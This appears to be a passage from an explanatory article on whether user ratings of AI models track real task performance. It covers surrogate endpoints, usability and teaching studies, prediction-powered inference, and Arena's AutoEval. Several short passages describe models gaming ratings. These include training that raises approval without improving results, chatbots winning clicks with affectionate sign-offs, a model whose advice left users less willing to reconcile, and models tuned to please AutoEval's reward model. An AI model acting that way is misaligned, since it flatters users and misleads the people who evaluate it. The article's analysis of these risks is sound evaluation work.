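The gap between the average ratings is

R(A) − R(B) = [P(A) − P(B)] + [L(A) − L(B)] = −10 + 15 = +5.

The better performer therefore gets the higher rating unless the other model is more pleasant by a larger margin. Ratings are safest to use when the two models have a similar manner or when one performs far better. A study of one model's users can't detect this problem because, in this example, the model is equally pleasant to all of them.

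Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses it and another weakness of Prentice's criteria, that the surrogate and the outcome may have common causes. With AI models, task difficulty is an obvious common cause. Easy tasks lead to more successes and happier users, so ratings would correlate with success even if users couldn't tell a good model from a bad one.

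*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard for surrogates very high and probably unrealistic. A company with a record of past experiments can use a looser test. If it has run 30 A/B tests that measured both ratings and accuracy, it can count how often the higher-rated version was also more accurate. That count is more useful than a correlation across users, because the company wants to predict differences between versions.

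But the record may not apply to a new kind of change. A marker that meets Prentice's criteria for one treatment can fail them for another. If the 30 tests all compared models with different amounts of knowledge, they provide little evidence that ratings would predict outcomes for a new version that differs mainly in tone.

### Evidence from software and teaching

Researchers in other fields have compared approval with performance for much longer than AI researchers have. In software, Nielsen and Levy (1994) examined 57 studies and found that in about three quarters of cases, people preferred the system they performed better with. A buyer who followed users' preferences would have done much better than chance but still picked the worse performer about one time in four.

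In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) obtained the raw data from 73 later studies and found weaker links. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.16 with task accuracy and 0.20 with efficiency. In six studies that asked people to judge their own accuracy, those judgments had an average correlation of 0.22 with actual accuracy, which was not significantly different from zero.

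These results conflict less than they appear to. Nielsen and Levy asked which system did better, while Hornbæk and Law mostly measured whether individual people who did better were also more satisfied. A difference can also matter in practice even when the correlation is small. In the studies that recorded both errors and preferences, error rates were about 13% with the systems people preferred and 18% with the others.

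The evidence from teaching is less favourable to ratings. Universities often use student ratings to judge teachers, and an influential 1981 analysis found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and learning. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, combined 97 studies of courses in which different teachers taught separate groups of students. The average correlation was 0.23. It fell to 0.12 after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. In the 34 studies that also controlled for students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected correlation was −0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.07.

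In a randomised experiment, students felt they had learned more from the teaching method that produced lower test scores. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, had 149 Harvard physics students attend one polished lecture and one class in which they first tried the problems in small groups. The handouts and solutions were the same. After the group work, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning less.

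This reversal doesn't always happen. In a later randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more from the active session. They were further into their education, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. A school can't assume that different groups of students give equally informative ratings.

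### Four conditions for trusting a rating

The formula R = P + L suggests that a rating can replace a measurement of performance only if the user perceives P accurately and L either counts as part of the goal or differs little between the models.

A rating can stand in for a measured outcome when the user can check the result. Otherwise, her rating depends on how well she thinks she did. In *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, Sauro analysed 19,576 attempts at tasks in software tests. Users failed 5,594 of them, and gave the highest possible rating after 14% of those failures. Sauro thinks one major reason is that users often didn't know they had failed.

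His data also suggest that the lowest rating is more informative than the top rating. About 71% of all attempts succeeded. The success rate was 83% for attempts with the top rating, 12 points higher, and 22% for attempts with the lowest rating, 49 points lower.

**The benefit is immediate.** A user can only judge a benefit that has already happened. If she rates a study aid before the exam, she is predicting how much it will help her. The rating should also come soon after the result, while she remembers it. In *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), Sauro and Lewis analysed 90 software tests. Correlations among the usability measures were 0.44 to 0.60 when users rated each task straight after doing it, but 0.16 to 0.24 when a single satisfaction rating for the whole test was used instead. Memory may not be the only reason, since a rating of one task is also more specific.

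A rating can stand in for a measured outcome when the goal is to please the user. Enjoyment is then part of the outcome, so a model that people enjoy more is better for that purpose.

**The developer did not train the model on the rating.** Training on a rating can raise it in whatever way is easiest. In the worked example, a developer could train B to be as pleasant as A, which would raise B's rating from 75 to 90 without improving anyone's performance. The link between ratings and performance in older models would then be a poor basis for predicting performance with the new one.

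A task doesn't have to meet all four conditions. If pleasing the user is the whole goal, her rating measures it directly. Otherwise, she has to be able to check the result, and she has to do so before she rates it. Even then, a pleasant style may earn a model a better rating than it deserves, so a narrow question such as "Did the program run?" is safer than asking for a star rating.

Training on human preferences is a concern in both cases. Even when the goal is to please, a model may learn to win clicks in ways people don't much enjoy, like the repeated affectionate sign-offs from Meta's chatbot. Developers train most chatbots on some form of human preference, so few models are entirely free of this concern. A firm's private survey is safer than public votes because no developer has trained on it, but the firm's staff may share the tastes of the people whose votes shaped the model.

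These conditions concern what a rating measures, but the firm also needs a fair comparison between models. Ratings from people who chose their own model can mislead even if every user judges her results perfectly.

### A poem, a code fix, medical advice and a quarrel

The first three conditions depend on the task, so the same user's ratings may be good evidence for one request and poor evidence for another.

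| Request | Can the user check the result? | Is the benefit immediate? | Is pleasing her the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A poem for her own enjoyment** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **A fix for a bug in her code** | Mostly, by running it | Partly | No |
| **Advice about a medical symptom** | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| **Advice about a quarrel with a friend** | Only her side of it | No | Only in part |

When a user asks for a poem for her own enjoyment, her rating is the outcome. An expert might find the rhymes poor, but she didn't ask for a poem that an expert would like. If she wants to read it at a wedding or enter it in a competition, her rating is no longer the outcome, because the guests or the judges decide whether it succeeds.

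A user's rating of the code fix can stand in for some measured outcomes but not others. If the program crashed before and runs now, she can see that the fix worked, and her approval is good evidence that it did. She may not see that it has slowed the program down or opened a security hole. A company could get a more reliable rating by asking for it after she has run her tests, then asking a week later whether she had to undo the change. For a comparison between models, running a thorough set of tests on each fix would be better still.

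A patient can report whether medical advice was clear and respectful, but she usually can't tell whether it was right. Clarity matters because people may ignore advice they don't understand. But most headaches are harmless, so a patient with a headache may stay at home, feel better the next day, and praise a chatbot that overlooked a serious warning sign. Doctors can check whether the advice was appropriate given what she reported, and researchers can measure what people do after reading it.

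The quarrel is the hardest case because the user may believe she can judge the advice. She knows whether it comforted her, and comfort is a real benefit. But she has told only her side, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave better ratings to the model that left them less willing to make peace. Researchers could usefully check whether the two friends are on good terms a month later, ideally by asking both. Ending a friendship is sometimes the right choice, so they would also need to ask whether she regrets what she did.

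### Correcting ratings with a few checked outcomes

A company can still use ratings it doesn't trust if it checks them against measured outcomes on a small random sample of tasks, estimates how far off they are, and corrects for the error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general version of this method for machine-learning predictions. When used to estimate an average, it is the same as the difference estimator, an older technique from survey research.

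Suppose a company has thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for 10,000 tasks and treats each thumbs-up as a prediction that the task succeeded. The ratings predict a success rate of 80%. Experts then check another 200 tasks, drawn at random from the same work. The ratings for those also predict 80%, but only 68% succeeded. The ratings are therefore 12 points too high, and the corrected estimate is

80% − (80% − 68%) = 68%.

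This is the same estimate as the 200 checks give alone. The ratings change the estimate when the checked sample is unusual. If the ratings for the 10,000 tasks had averaged 83%, that would suggest the 200 checked tasks happened to be slightly harder than the rest, and the corrected estimate would be 83% − 12% = 71%.

The ratings can also reduce the uncertainty. Write Y for whether a task succeeded (1 or 0) and f for what the rating predicted. With n checked tasks and N others, the 95% margin of error is

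1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N).

To calculate it, the company needs to know how often individual ratings were wrong, as well as the average error. Suppose that 160 of the checked tasks had a thumbs-up, of which 28 failed, and 40 had a thumbs-down, of which 4 succeeded. The error f − Y is then +1 for 28 tasks, −1 for 4 and 0 for the other 168. Its variance is 32/200 − 0.12², or about 0.146. The variance of the predictions is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The margin is therefore

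1.96 × √(0.146/200 + 0.16/10,000) = 0.053,

or 5.3 percentage points either way. Without the ratings, it would be 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32/200), or 6.5 points. The company would have to check about 290 tasks to get the smaller margin from checks alone. If it had simply trusted the 10,000 ratings, it would have reported 80% with a margin of less than one point, which looks far more precise but is wrong by 12 points.

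Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 checks. Collecting another million ratings would still leave the margin at about 5.3 points.

### When the ratings are poor

Bad ratings can make the corrected estimate less certain than the checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the ratings a weight, λ, between ignoring them (λ = 0) and using them in full (λ = 1). The estimate becomes

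λ × (average f on the N tasks) + average of (Y − λf) on the n checked tasks.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to automatic measures of AI quality, notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. With a suitable λ, its variance is no larger than that of the checks alone. Minimising the variance gives

λ = covariance of f and Y / [variance of f × (1 + n/N)].

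The table compares the ratings from the example with a less reliable set. The less reliable ratings have the same average error of 12 points, but 45 of the 160 tasks with a thumbs-up failed and 21 of the 40 with a thumbs-down succeeded.

| | Reliable ratings | Unreliable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with success | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Margin from checks alone | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Margin with ratings in full (λ = 1) | 5.3 points | 7.8 points |
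| Best weight λ | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Margin with the best weight | 5.1 points | 6.4 points |
| Checks needed for that margin without ratings | 322 | 206 |

The correlation of 0.62 is slightly above the range that Sauro and Lewis found for ratings given straight after a task, while 0.17 is close to the correlation Hornbæk and Law found between accuracy and satisfaction. At a correlation of 0.62, 200 checks combined with the ratings give as precise an estimate as 322 checks alone. At 0.17, 10,000 ratings save the company only six checks.

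The correction works only if the checked tasks are drawn at random from the same kind of work as the unchecked ones. If experts check only tasks that users complained about, they will overestimate the failure rate and correct too far. The company also has to choose its method for turning ratings into predictions before it looks at the 200 results, or choose it using separate data.

Most users never leave a rating. If the 10,000 tasks include only rated ones, the estimate applies only to rated tasks. To cover all its users, a company can treat "no rating" as a third response and assign it a predicted success rate, such as 70%. If that prediction is wrong, random checks of unrated tasks will correct it.

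To compare two models, the company has to check a sample from each. In the earlier example, A's ratings were 20 points above its users' performance and B's were 5 points above. If the company measured the error only for B and subtracted 5 points from both, A would still appear ahead. Separate checks also make the comparison less certain. If each model's estimate has a margin of 5.1 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 7.2, so the company could detect a 10-point gap but would probably miss a 3-point one.

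This approach can use ratings that don't satisfy Prentice's criterion, because the company measures how far they fall short and widens the margin to compensate.

### AutoEval and the prediction of votes

Human votes are themselves slow to collect, and Arena has introduced a surrogate for them. Arena launched AutoEval on 30 July 2026. It uses a reward model, trained on millions of votes, to predict how people would vote on a new model. Arena describes the process in four steps:

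1. It takes real prompts from its site, along with the answers that other models gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability that the new model would win.
4. Arena combines these predicted votes with human votes on the other models to calculate a score.

Predicting the scores gives a ranking in under an hour instead of days. Arena labels these scores as predictions and updates them once enough people have voted.

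To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. When comparing two models, AutoEval picked the right winner more than 90% of the time if the true gap was over 10 points, and every time if it was over 15. These are strong results, partly because the reward model was tested on models newer than its training data.

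The "performance" gaps Arena reports here are gaps in scores based on votes. The test shows that AutoEval predicts which models Arena's voters will prefer, but it included no independent measure of correctness, so it doesn't show that the preferred models give more correct answers.

A near-perfect link to votes also does little to strengthen a weak link between votes and performance. Suppose that votes and some measure of performance have a correlation of 0.5 across models. If AutoEval's correlation with votes is 0.98, its correlation with performance must lie between

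0.98 × 0.5 − √[(1 − 0.98²)(1 − 0.5²)] = 0.32

and, with a plus sign in place of the minus, 0.66. The figure of 0.5 is invented, but the calculation shows that a correlation of 0.98 with votes is compatible with a modest correlation with performance.

AutoEval has limits even as a predictor of votes. A correlation across more than 40 models can be very high because some are much better liked than others, even when the order of close competitors is uncertain. In November 2026, the top two models in Arena's text ranking were 7 points apart, less than the 10-point gap for which Arena reports its 90% accuracy. People's preferences also change, and Arena acknowledges it has to keep adapting the reward model to recent votes.

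Training could weaken the link further. If developers learn what AutoEval's reward model scores highly, they may train models to give answers that get high scores but that people like less. The models in Arena's test may not have been trained this way, since many were presumably in training before AutoEval launched. Arena's later human votes are a good safeguard because they would show when the reward model had overrated a model, though not when voters had overrated it too.

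Arena says that AutoEval is accurate enough to "drive critical model selection decisions", such as choosing which models from a large pool to test fully. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to know which of 20 versions people will like best. But a hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions would need evidence that its answers are accurate.

Arena has begun to collect some of that evidence. Two weeks before it launched AutoEval, it introduced a ranking that also reflects the factual accuracy of models' responses. If it published separate accuracy scores for the models in its AutoEval test, researchers could see how often the model with the higher predicted vote was also more accurate.
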